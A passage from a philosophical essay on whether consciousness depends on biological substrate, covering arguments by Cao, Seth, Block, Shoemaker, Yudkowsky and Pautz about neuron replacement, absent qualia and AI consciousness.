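In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with different physical make-ups share some psychological states. Cao thinks this was much less likely than it seemed, because what a part has to do limits what it can be made of. The limits are tighter when a part has many connected jobs, as the brain's parts do because of how they evolved. Dopamine, for example, helps control thought and also affects blood flow, so a substitute that handled only one of these would disturb the other.

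Seth recounts an experiment that shows how this can happen. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a process modelled on natural selection to configure electronic chips for various tasks, instead of designing the circuits himself. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply. Others worked only at a particular room temperature, which Thompson tried to fix by evolving them in fridges set to different temperatures. Engineers normally avoid designs like these, but natural selection doesn't rule them out, and it has shaped brains for far longer than Thompson's process shaped his chips.

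Cao's conclusion is about function, and she says it is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organisation brings the same experience. If only living cells can have the organisation of a human brain, the principle may be true, but it would not show that anything made of silicon is conscious. The silicon duplicates in Chalmers's arguments could not exist, nor could an emulation whose synapses all responded exactly as a person's do. The seven-step argument would fail at its first step, before the comparison with kidneys became relevant. Seth adds that we can learn little about the actual world by imagining something the laws of nature rule out.

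Cao also gives an example that shows why her argument doesn't support Block's view. The brain's greyish-pink colour is not one of its functional properties, but probably no set of green materials could duplicate all the brain's functions. In the same way, a silicon duplicate might be impossible even if experience depended on organisation alone.

The argument is also strongest when it concerns everything a brain does. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about artificial versions of narrow abilities tested under restricted conditions, and she notes that researchers have had striking successes there. This limit matters because nobody knows how much of a brain's function an experience requires. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness*, says that a functional argument against computer consciousness must show both that some functional or behavioural feature is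 necessary for consciousness and that ordinary computers could not realistically have it. Nitric oxide may be necessary for an exact match to a frog's brain, but that does not show that a computer could never control a body as flexibly as a frog does. If frogs are conscious, that flexible control might be what their consciousness requires.

### How close is close enough?

Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind on these questions, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material makes sense. Two processes can differ by a millisecond or a few ions, and even differences this small are differences in what the system does. On his view, functional similarity comes in degrees, and there is no level at which a copy in a different material is exactly the same.

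He uses this against the thought experiments about gradual replacement. As the surgeon replaces neurons, small differences in timing and behaviour accumulate, so nobody can argue that experience must stay the same on the grounds that everything else has.

Chalmers replies that biological neurons are noisy. If a person repeats the same task, their neurons respond slightly differently each time, so a chip needs only to give a response that the neuron might have given. Godfrey-Smith answers that comparing single responses misses effects that build up over time, and that a neuron's activity keeps changing how it will respond.

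Some invented numbers make the disagreement clearer. Suppose that a neuron's response time varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond. A chip varies just as much but is 0.1 milliseconds slower on average. On any one occasion, nobody could tell them apart. In a chain of *n* steps, each triggering the next, the chips fall behind by an average of

0.1 × *n* milliseconds

while, if the random variations are independent, their combined standard deviation is only

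√*n* milliseconds

After 100 steps, the chips' lag and the random variation are both 10 milliseconds. After 10,000 steps, the lag is one second, but the random variation is a tenth of a second. So a small, consistent error can take a system outside the original's range even if each part stays within range. If the chips had no average delay, the lag would not build up, and Chalmers's reply would succeed. The lag would also not build up if events outside the brain kept resetting the chain, as the sight of a moving ball does for someone trying to catch it.

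Even where differences accumulate, they may not help Godfrey-Smith much. Joe, the man halfway through his operations, might praise the bright uniforms a second later than he would have before. If his experience has faded, he is still badly wrong about it, and Chalmers will find this nearly as implausible as he would without the delay. Godfrey-Smith has shown that the premise of identical function is false in practice. To show that the loss of experience is plausible, he would need a reason to think that experience depends on the particular functions that changed. He accepts that his objection leaves this open and says it only frees us to ask whether biological details matter.

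### Testing an electronic part

Researchers have already wired electronic neurons into living circuits like those that drive a lobster's stomach. The obvious check is whether the circuit still produces its rhythm, but a normal rhythm is only weak evidence that the device closely matches the neuron it replaces, because very different circuits can produce nearly the same rhythm.

A test on a single neuron can be more exact. An experimenter can inject the same electric current into a living cell and its electronic counterpart and compare their voltages from moment to moment. A close match would show that the device responds to those currents as the cell does. It would not show how the device would respond to nitric oxide, dopamine or glutamate from astrocytes, which the test left out, or whether the two would still match after a week of use. Cao counts a neuron's changes to its own state as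 part of its output, because they alter how it will respond next time.

She allows that one could ignore this capacity for change when copying what a brain does over a few hundred milliseconds, but she suspects that even then it helps keep the system stable. Doctors who judged dialysis by urea did not learn about the wastes that urea levels didn't reflect, and engineers who judge an artificial neuron by its voltage could likewise miss functions that voltage doesn't reflect.

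Engineers also build "neuromorphic" hardware, which resembles nerve tissue more closely than ordinary chips do. Some of these chips communicate in brief pulses, and others use continuously varying voltages instead of 1s and 0s. Other researchers connect living neurons to conventional electronics. Seth suggests that the more brainlike such hardware becomes, the more its functions will depend on what it is made of. If so, the devices most like neurons will give the least support to the idea that the material does not matter.

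### Block on mechanisms

Block argues that an artificial neuron might match the original perfectly and still lack something. When a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that one of the company's language models was sentient, Block pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. "We would be foolish to suppose that fact is unimportant," he wrote in a post that Pelczar quotes.

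Block developed the idea in a 2025 paper and explained it in January 2026 on a podcast hosted by the physicist Sean Carroll. He distinguishes a role (a pattern of causes and effects) from its realiser (the mechanism that carries it out). Relays, gears and electronic circuits can all realise the role of adding two numbers. Computational functionalists, who hold that the right computation is enough for consciousness, think only the role matters, but Block thinks the realiser may matter too.

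He thinks consciousness depends on the mechanism, not on particular atoms. Our neurons use certain ions, but he can imagine neurons that work in a similar way with different ones, or perhaps with silicon. In Carroll's comparison, an abacus and an electronic computer add by different processes, and that difference might matter, but it would not matter whether the abacus was made of iron or wood.

Block also argues that performing the computations that describe a process reproduces only some of its properties. A machine that performs the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning, but one that performs the computations that describe freezing need not freeze anything. We do not know whether consciousness is more like reasoning or more like freezing, so showing that a computer could compute everything a brain does would not settle whether the computer was conscious.

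He acknowledges that his evidence for a biological requirement is thin. He told Carroll only that he considers it as plausible as computational functionalism. In the paper he looks to evolution for clues. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that works almost entirely by electrical signals. The animals that people usually consider candidates for consciousness, from insects to mammals, all combine electrical and chemical signals.

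There is, however, a functional explanation for combining electrical and chemical signals. Godfrey-Smith points out that a purely electrical system might be fast but would be hard to rewire through learning, while chemical synapses are easy to modify but a purely chemical system would be slow. Any animal that needs to be quick and able to learn may end up with both, whatever conscious experience depends on. He does not see what the alternation between the two kinds of signal would explain about conscious experience.

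*Does consciousness require biology* raises a related objection to the paper, which is that any realiser must do something and so has a causal role too, at a lower level. If that lower-level role is what matters, Block's view becomes a form of functionalism that requires more detail. If it is not, the question is what else a mechanism could contribute, and how a scientist would test for it.

Block could accept much of this. A description of ions moving in a fluid is also a description of causes and effects, and he already allows for different ions. But he denies that a computer would meet the description by calculating where the ions would go. He does not yet have an account of why real movement of ions should produce experience when the calculation does not. Functionalists have no agreed account of why organisation should produce experience either, so there is reason to doubt both sides'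 confidence. Still, the gap in Block's account puts his proposal at a disadvantage if one prefers the theory with fewer requirements.

Schwitzgebel describes two systems that both learn, cooperate, make plans and talk about themselves, though only one is conscious. He thinks that anyone who believes in such a pair must deny that consciousness plays an important part in psychology. This doesn't follow, for the reason Juno_Watt gave about nephrons. Consciousness could play an important part in one system while something else did the same work in the other. Schwitzgebel has a stronger case when he says that the believer has the burden of proof, since nobody has to accept that a system lacks experience just because it could.

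### Seth on living machines

Seth argues for biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that a brain constantly predicts the causes of the signals it receives. Some of these signals come from inside the body, and predictions about them help keep the body alive. For example, a person's blood pressure rises as they stand up, which stops them from fainting. Seth thinks emotions feel good or bad because they are part of this kind of control, and that all experience ultimately grew out of it.

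He extends the argument to single cells. A cell continually rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, while a car factory makes cars, not factories. On his view, living things lack the clean division between material and processes that computers have between hardware and software. So we have less reason to expect that a living thing's processes could run on something else.

Seth's argument about energy supports the same conclusion. A program can outlast any machine it runs on because computers use energy to correct errors, which keeps each 1 a 1. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that if they compute at all, their computations probably can't be separated from the tissue that performs them. But this would at most explain why brains compute efficiently. A less efficient machine might still approximate the same computation closely enough, and Seth leaves open whether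 an approximation would be enough for experience.

He sorts the possibilities for conscious AI by what consciousness might depend on:

| What consciousness depends on | What a conscious machine would need |
|---|---|
| Computation that comes with intelligence | Enough intelligence |
| A particular kind of computation | The right program on an ordinary computer |
| Computation that only some materials can perform | Special hardware, which might have to be alive |
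| Functions that are not computations, such as those involving fields or exact timing | A material that can perform those functions |
| The material properties of living things | Those properties themselves |

Seth finds the first possibility implausible and doubts the second. He concludes that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, and that the prospect becomes more realistic as machines become more like brains or living things. Godfrey-Smith likewise thinks that conscious AI would need new hardware, though it might not have to be alive. Seth and Block are closer than Block suggested when he told Carroll that Seth cares about the material while he himself cares about mechanisms. Seth denies that life must be based on carbon, and several of the processes he discusses are mechanisms in Block's sense.

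Much of Seth's evidence concerns functional contributions, such as keeping blood pressure steady or repairing a boundary. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. A robot could monitor its battery and temperature, predict shortages and act to prevent them. Seth can reply that the robot does not rebuild itself from within as a cell does. He would then have to explain why experience needs rebuilding as well as regulation. His account of emotion seems to explain only why experience might need regulation. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, goes further. It points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

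Seth also relies on the familiar point that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* answers that a simulated calculator really adds and multiplies. Seth agrees about calculators, because adding is a computation and simulating a computation carries it out. The examples therefore don't settle the disagreement, which is about whether experience is a computation.

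## Would a missing experience change what the person says?

If a person's artificial neurons left out whatever experience needs but fired exactly as the originals would have, the person would go on talking about tastes and colours as before. Some philosophers think experience could never go missing in this way. They argue that if it could, without changing what anyone says or believes, nobody could know about experience in the first place. Both this argument and the kind of reply that Juno_Watt gave are decades older than the exchange on LessWrong.

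### Shoemaker's argument

Shoemaker (1975), in *Functionalism and Qualia*, defended functionalism against an objection by Ned Block and Jerry Fodor. They had suggested that a state might have all the causes and effects of pain and yet not feel like anything, which philosophers call "absent qualia". If this can happen, there is more to pain than its causes and effects, and functionalism is false.

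Sydney Shoemaker pointed out that the effects of pain include beliefs. A burn makes a person pull their hand away and believe that something is wrong with the hand. It also makes them believe they feel a certain way, which Shoemaker called a "qualitative belief". A state with all of pain's effects would produce this belief too, so a person in that state would believe they were in pain even if they felt nothing.

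It is hard to see what could count as evidence that this person is not in pain, since their behaviour and introspection both indicate that they are. A brain scan might show that they lack a neural state that other people have when in pain. But other people also have only their own behaviour and introspection to show that they are in pain. If that evidence is not good enough in this case, then none of us knows that we have ever felt anything.

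Block later set out the argument in four steps, which are roughly these:

1. If absent qualia are possible, then the way pain feels is entirely independent of its causal powers.
2. Nobody can know about a feature of a mental state that is entirely independent of the state's causal powers.
3. People do know how their pain feels.
4. So absent qualia are not possible.

The second step relies on a causal theory of knowledge, according to which we can know about something only if it affects other things, including our beliefs. Shoemaker added that, on a similar theory of reference, we could not even name a feature that had no such effects. He thought it absurd that people who talk about how they feel might be talking about something unknowable.

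Shoemaker did allow that qualia might be inverted, so that one person's experience of red is like another's experience of green. He thought our only reason to believe this was that people could detect such a swap in themselves. Someone whose colour experiences were swapped overnight would remember how tomatoes used to look. On his view, a person's functional organisation determines whether they have experiences and which of those experiences are alike, but not the particular quality of each one. In *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, Chalmers disagrees even about likeness, because he thinks it depends only on the experiences themselves.

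Shoemaker weakened his own first step by allowing inverted qualia. If the quality one person experiences when seeing red can do the job that a different quality does in someone else, then each could be replaced by the other. It does not follow that either quality does nothing in the person who has it.

### Block's hydraulic computer

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, rejected the first step. He used the term "ersatz pain" for a state that has the causes and effects of pain but no feeling. He argued that even if ersatz pain is possible, the feeling of genuine pain may be crucial to producing effects that ersatz pain produces in another way.

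Block compared pain to a hydraulic computer, which works by moving fluid. The fluid matters to how that computer works, even though an electrical computer can do the same calculations without any. Similarly, springs matter in the mousetraps that have them, even though some mousetraps have none. These comparisons have the same form as the one with dialysis, and Block published them 33 years before Juno_Watt's comment.

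Block thought Shoemaker was imagining qualia as being like the colour of the wires inside a computer that nobody can open. The colour makes no difference to what the computer does, so nobody outside could ever discover it. The colour is like the metal clip on the kidney in the causal model. Block replied that someone who believes in absent qualia can think of qualia as the fluid instead.

Block described a possible case of ersatz pain in which a body that looks human has a little man inside its head. Lights show the man what the sense organs are detecting. He looks up each pattern of lights in an enormous table and presses the buttons listed there, which move the body. When you would call for aspirin because of a headache, the body calls for aspirin too. Block did not think this proved that absent qualia are possible, because intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. But even if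 the body has only ersatz pain, that is no reason to think that the feeling of your headache does nothing.

Block found the mistake in the phrase "entirely independent of its causal powers", which has a strong and a weak reading:

| Reading | Applied to pain | Applied to kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Pain could lose its feeling and still have the same effects. | A kidney could lose its nephrons and still clean the blood. |
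| Weak | Some other state could have the same effects as pain without the feeling. | Something else could clean the blood without nephrons. |

The possibility of absent qualia implies only the weak reading, but the second step of Shoemaker's argument is plausible only on the strong one. On the weak reading, that step would mean we cannot know about any feature of a state if another state without it could have the same effects. Someone who believes in absent qualia has no reason to accept this.

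Block also explained why a functionalist might overlook the difference. If pain is just a causal role, then any state with that role is pain, and the two readings are equivalent. But Shoemaker could not assume this, because his argument was supposed to defend functionalism.

In *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981), Shoemaker stood by his conclusion. He noted that the dispute mattered beyond a single argument, because functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind if a state with no feeling can be functionally equivalent to pain.

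Block's distinction leaves part of Shoemaker's 1975 paper unanswered. Even if Block is right that the feeling of a headache causes the belief that one's head hurts, an ersatz headache would have caused the same belief. So Shoemaker can still ask what entitles any of us to deny that our own pains are ersatz.

### The Anti-Zombie Principle

Yudkowsky also argues from the fact that experience affects what people say. In his reply to Juno_Watt, he linked to essays including his own *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (2008). It begins with his argument against zombies, which relies on the fact that people can notice their own awareness and say so. Yudkowsky wanted to know how far this argument extends.

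He considers someone who claims that flipping a switch across the room will end your consciousness, although the switch is not connected to you. The switch does affect you physically, so we cannot dismiss the claim by saying that it doesn't. The gravity of a one-gram switch ten metres away would accelerate you at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared. But this effect is far smaller than the random jostling that heat causes in your brain, so you should not expect the switch to disturb whatever makes you talk about consciousness very much.

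Yudkowsky argues that consciousness is among the causes of talk about consciousness, so anything that ends consciousness should also stop the talk. If an event leaves your inner speech and its causes largely unchanged, he concludes, it is reasonable to expect that you will remain conscious. He does not define consciousness as whatever talks about consciousness, and he accepts that a chatbot could reuse human remarks on the subject.

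The corresponding principle for kidneys would be that anything that stops the nephrons working should leave the blood dirty. That is a good rule unless a dialysis machine is cleaning the blood instead. Likewise, Yudkowsky's principle works well for switches, which put nothing in the place of experience. Artificial neurons are a harder case because they may put something in its place.

The essay ends with the dialogue that Juno_Watt and FeepingCreature later discussed. Albert proposes to replace a person's neurons with tiny robots, one at a time, so accurately that the change affects behaviour less than thermal noise does. Bernice thinks nobody conscious would be left, while Charles thinks somebody conscious would be left, but not him. When Albert says the operation has not disturbed the true cause of Charles's talk about himself, Charles answers that it has, because it has replaced that cause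 with a different one. He is talking about personal identity, but Juno_Watt's answer about experience has the same form.

Albert compares the operation to flipping the switch, since both make a difference that instruments could detect but that does not matter to the cause of the talk. However, the switch slightly changes everything in the brain, down to the atoms. The robots only slightly change the signals that neurons send, but they greatly change what is inside the neurons. The comparison with thermal noise therefore holds only if the cause of the talk consists of signals. Yudkowsky sides with Albert but leaves his reasons for later essays.

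In the exchange with Juno_Watt, he did argue that an unconscious emulation would require too great a coincidence, because a completely new cause would have to produce the same talk by accident. Juno_Watt replied that it would be no accident, since the builders set out to reproduce that talk.

Yudkowsky can reply that the new cause would not be different in the sense he meant. He meant a cause with a different structure, and a faithful copy has the same structure as the brain at the level of synapses. But this guarantees that experience is still among the causes only if nothing below that level matters to experience, and Juno_Watt doubted that.

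### Two triggers for the same spike

A small model shows how experience could cause what a person says about it even if a chip without experience would make the person say the same. Suppose that a certain neuron fires when someone sees a tomato, and that this spike makes the person say "red". In the brain, a physical property called Q triggers the spike. We assume, with the identity theory, that Q is the experience of red. In an artificial neuron, a different state, R, triggers the spike. (A real experience would probably involve many neurons, but one is enough to show the logic.)

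Let 1 mean that something is present and 0 that it is absent. Then

spike = 1 if Q = 1 or R = 1, and 0 otherwise

remark = spike

| System | Is there a tomato? | Q | R | Spike | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | "Red" |
| Brain | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Chip | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 | "Red" |
| Chip | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the brain, if somebody blocks Q while the tomato is in view and R stays at 0, the spike does not occur and the person does not say "red". Q is therefore a cause by Woodward's test and an actual cause by Halpern's definition. In the chip, R is the cause, and blocking Q would change nothing because Q is absent.

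Nobody can tell from the remark which system produced it, because both systems are certain to say "red" when shown a tomato. Similarly, if smoke from a kitchen fire sets off an alarm that also responds to steam, nobody could tell from the sound alone that smoke was the cause.

The model also limits what the rest of the brain can learn about Q. Once we know that the spike has occurred, it makes no difference to the probability of the remark whether Q or R triggered it:

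P(remark | spike and Q) = P(remark | spike and R)

If Q had a further feature that never affected a spike, the person could not form a belief that depended on that feature. An identity theorist can say that experience causes people's beliefs about it, but must accept that those beliefs are sensitive only to differences in experience that also change signals.

Juno_Watt seemed to want more than this, claiming that Charles would notice a change in his experience after the operation but would not report it. A commenter called ESRogs asked what sort of change someone could notice but not report. Juno_Watt answered that tomatoes might look different to Charles although he still called them red, and that he might be unable to remember the change or think about it. ESRogs replied that the operation must then have affected Charles's memory too, since otherwise he could have said that tomatoes looked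 darker than before.

ESRogs was right to press the point. In the model, Charles would remember the old colour and compare it with the new one after the spike, and everything after the spike is the same in both systems. So his experience could change without his realising it. If "noticing" means only having the new experience, then Charles does notice, but people don't usually use the word that way.

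### Duplicates that match atom for atom

A zombie has all the same physical states as a person. If Q is a physical property, the person's physical duplicate has Q too, so it sees red and is not a zombie. If Q is not physical, the zombie can lack it. The zombie still says "red", even though it has no R in place of Q, since R would be a physical difference. This is like removing the metal clip from the kidney, not like replacing the nephrons with a machine, so Juno_Watt could treat zombies and emulations differently.

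The case is more complicated for Russellian monists, who think that physics describes only what matter does, and that the properties underlying this behavior also make up experience. Pautz (2020) explains in *Consciousness and Coincidence* that, on their view, we can conceive of different underlying properties doing the same work without producing experience. Such a zombie would match a person in everything physics describes, but the person's underlying properties would have been replaced rather than just removed.

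### How do I know that I am not the duplicate?

FeepingCreature asked how Juno_Watt could be so certain that qualia caused Juno_Watt's own talk about qualia, if an emulation's talk about them has some other cause. The emulation would be just as certain that qualia caused its talk. Shoemaker asked a similar question about evidence.

One answer is that knowledge depends partly on a person's circumstances. When a smoke alarm sounds, we can know there is smoke if steam hardly ever sets it off. Similarly, people can know they have Q if Q causes their belief and substitutes for Q are rare. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a brain made of chips and lacks Q. Everybody believes they have Q, and 999 in 1,000 are right. If surgeons secretly replaced the brains of half the population with chips overnight, only half would be right, and nobody could tell which half they were in by introspecting more carefully.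 Since nobody has a brain made of chips today, people's belief that they have Q is reliable.

After the secret operations, an X-ray would show whether someone had neurons or chips. It seems very strange that a person might have to go to a hospital to find out whether they were conscious. Even then, they could draw a conclusion about experience from the X-ray only if they already knew that experience is Q, and not something that Q and R have in common. This answer explains how people could know that they have experience if the identity theory is true, but it gives them no evidence for the theory.

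Pautz describes another answer, on which the duplicate is not mistaken. Philosophers often imagine a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When the inhabitants call it "water", what they say is true, because they use the word for their own liquid. Similarly, when a silicon duplicate says it is having an orange after-image, it may be accurately and reliably describing its own state, which Pautz calls an "ersatz-experience".

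On this account neither of them is deceived, but it is hard to see why the difference between them matters. Pautz thinks identity theorists should probably accept that the duplicate's states are as valuable as ours, and as good a basis for knowledge, because the physical difference is trivial. If so, someone who becomes an emulation may lose experience but gains something just as good. This will not satisfy people who fear that they would lose something that matters by becoming an emulation.

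A third answer is that we are acquainted with our experience, meaning that we are directly aware of it in a way that does not depend on its causing a belief. If so, the experience itself is part of our evidence, and a duplicate without experience lacks that evidence even though it makes the same claims. On this view, Shoemaker is wrong to assume that a feature must have causal influence for us to know about it. Chalmers (2018) favours a theory on which consciousness involves acquaintance, both with qualities such as colours and with experience itself.

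Pautz also believes he is sometimes certain of having an experience, but doubts that acquaintance explains this certainty. He imagines a world in which people are acquainted with the redness of a tomato. If they heard a strong but misleading argument that colours are illusions, they should become less confident that the tomato was red. So acquaintance with something does not guarantee certainty about it. He suggests that our certainty about experience may have no explanation, or that we may have to settle for good reasons that fall short of certainty.

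Nobody else can check a claim based on acquaintance, either. The duplicate would also say that it was directly aware of its experience, and would find the theory just as convincing. A defender can reply that something can be evidence without persuading other people. But the defender then has to accept that two people can reason in exactly the same way to the same conclusion and only one of them be justified.

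### Would it be luck that we are right?

In the same article, Chalmers discusses what he calls the "meta-problem" of consciousness, the problem of explaining, without mentioning consciousness, why people say that consciousness is puzzling. He thinks that whatever produces consciousness should also play a central role in producing people's judgements that it is puzzling, because it would be very strange if the two had little to do with each other.

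Biological theories seem to fail this test if they allow unconscious silicon duplicates. The duplicates would find consciousness just as puzzling, so the biological mechanism does not seem essential to the explanation. In a footnote, Chalmers suggests a reply of the same form as the dialysis comparison. The mechanism may not be necessary for the judgements, but it causes them in the systems that have it. He calls the general view "realizationism", because consciousness realises, or carries out, the processes that lead to the judgements. He is attracted to one version of it.

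Chalmers also sets out an argument that our beliefs about consciousness may have nothing to support them:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

He says that much depends on what "independent" means, and the model with Q shows why. We can explain the remark in both systems by saying that something triggers a spike when a tomato is in view. This explanation does not mention Q, but in the brain Q triggers the spike. An explanation can leave out a cause without implying that the cause did nothing, just as we can say that something filters the blood without implying that the kidneys do nothing.

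Chalmers is still uneasy. In a passage that Pautz quotes, he writes that if the same processes could have run without consciousness, it seems lucky that they did not. Consciousness then looks like "something of a fortunate and optional extra". The difficulty is worse if consciousness merely accompanies the processes, because consciousness then has no influence on our beliefs about it. Realizationism avoids this problem but leaves open why the processes run on consciousness and not on something else.

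Pautz thinks the identity theorist has nothing mysterious to explain here. The fact to be explained is just that our brains run on carbon-based states rather than silicon ones, which he finds unremarkable, unlike a monkey typing a line of Shakespeare.

The comparison with kidneys supports Pautz up to a point. Kidneys might have evolved a different filter, but a physiologist who believes that nephrons clean the blood is not right by luck, because she would have believed something else if she had found a different filter. A person with R in place of Q, however, would still have said "I am having an experience". To deny that people with Q are right by luck when they say this, the identity theorist has to add, as in the Twin Earth example, that the words would then have meant something else.

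Another coincidence worries Pautz more. Pleasant tastes seem to be good in themselves and to give us a reason to go on eating, while disgusting tastes give us a reason to stop. We can imagine people who are physically just like us but to whom oranges taste like rotten flesh, even as they gobble them up and say how delicious they are. If experiences are distinct from brain states, and brain states cause all our behaviour, it is hard to explain why our experiences suit our behaviour so well. Pautz calls this the "normative harmony problem" and admits that he has no good solution.

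An identity theorist could solve this problem by saying that a sensation is bad only because we want it to stop and try to avoid it. But the silicon duplicate also tries to avoid the state that makes it scream, so by this standard that state is as bad for the duplicate as pain is for us, even if it is not strictly pain. Pautz rejects the identity theory, partly because he finds it obvious that some experiences are good or bad by their nature.

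White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main views of consciousness can explain why people describe it as puzzling. He thinks we cannot decide which explanation is correct for a given person without already assuming one of the views. For example, an identity theorist explains the brain's remark in the model by Q, and a functionalist explains it by the role that Q shares with R, but both predict the same remark.

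### Looking for a difference elsewhere

In dialysis patients, the lack of erythropoietin showed up in a blood count even though the machine was removing urea. An emulation that matches every synaptic signal leaves far fewer ways to detect that something is missing. What the person says, remembers and does depends on those signals, so every test of speech, memory or behavior would give the same result. We can try the equivalent of the hormone injection in the model by putting Q back into the chip while R is still working. Both Q and R are now 1, but the spike occurs as before, and the person does not say that anything has returned.

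A brain and a chip would differ in many measurable ways below the level of the synapse, such as in the movement of ions or the release of chemicals. Any of these differences might matter for experience, but we have no test for experience comparable to a blood count.
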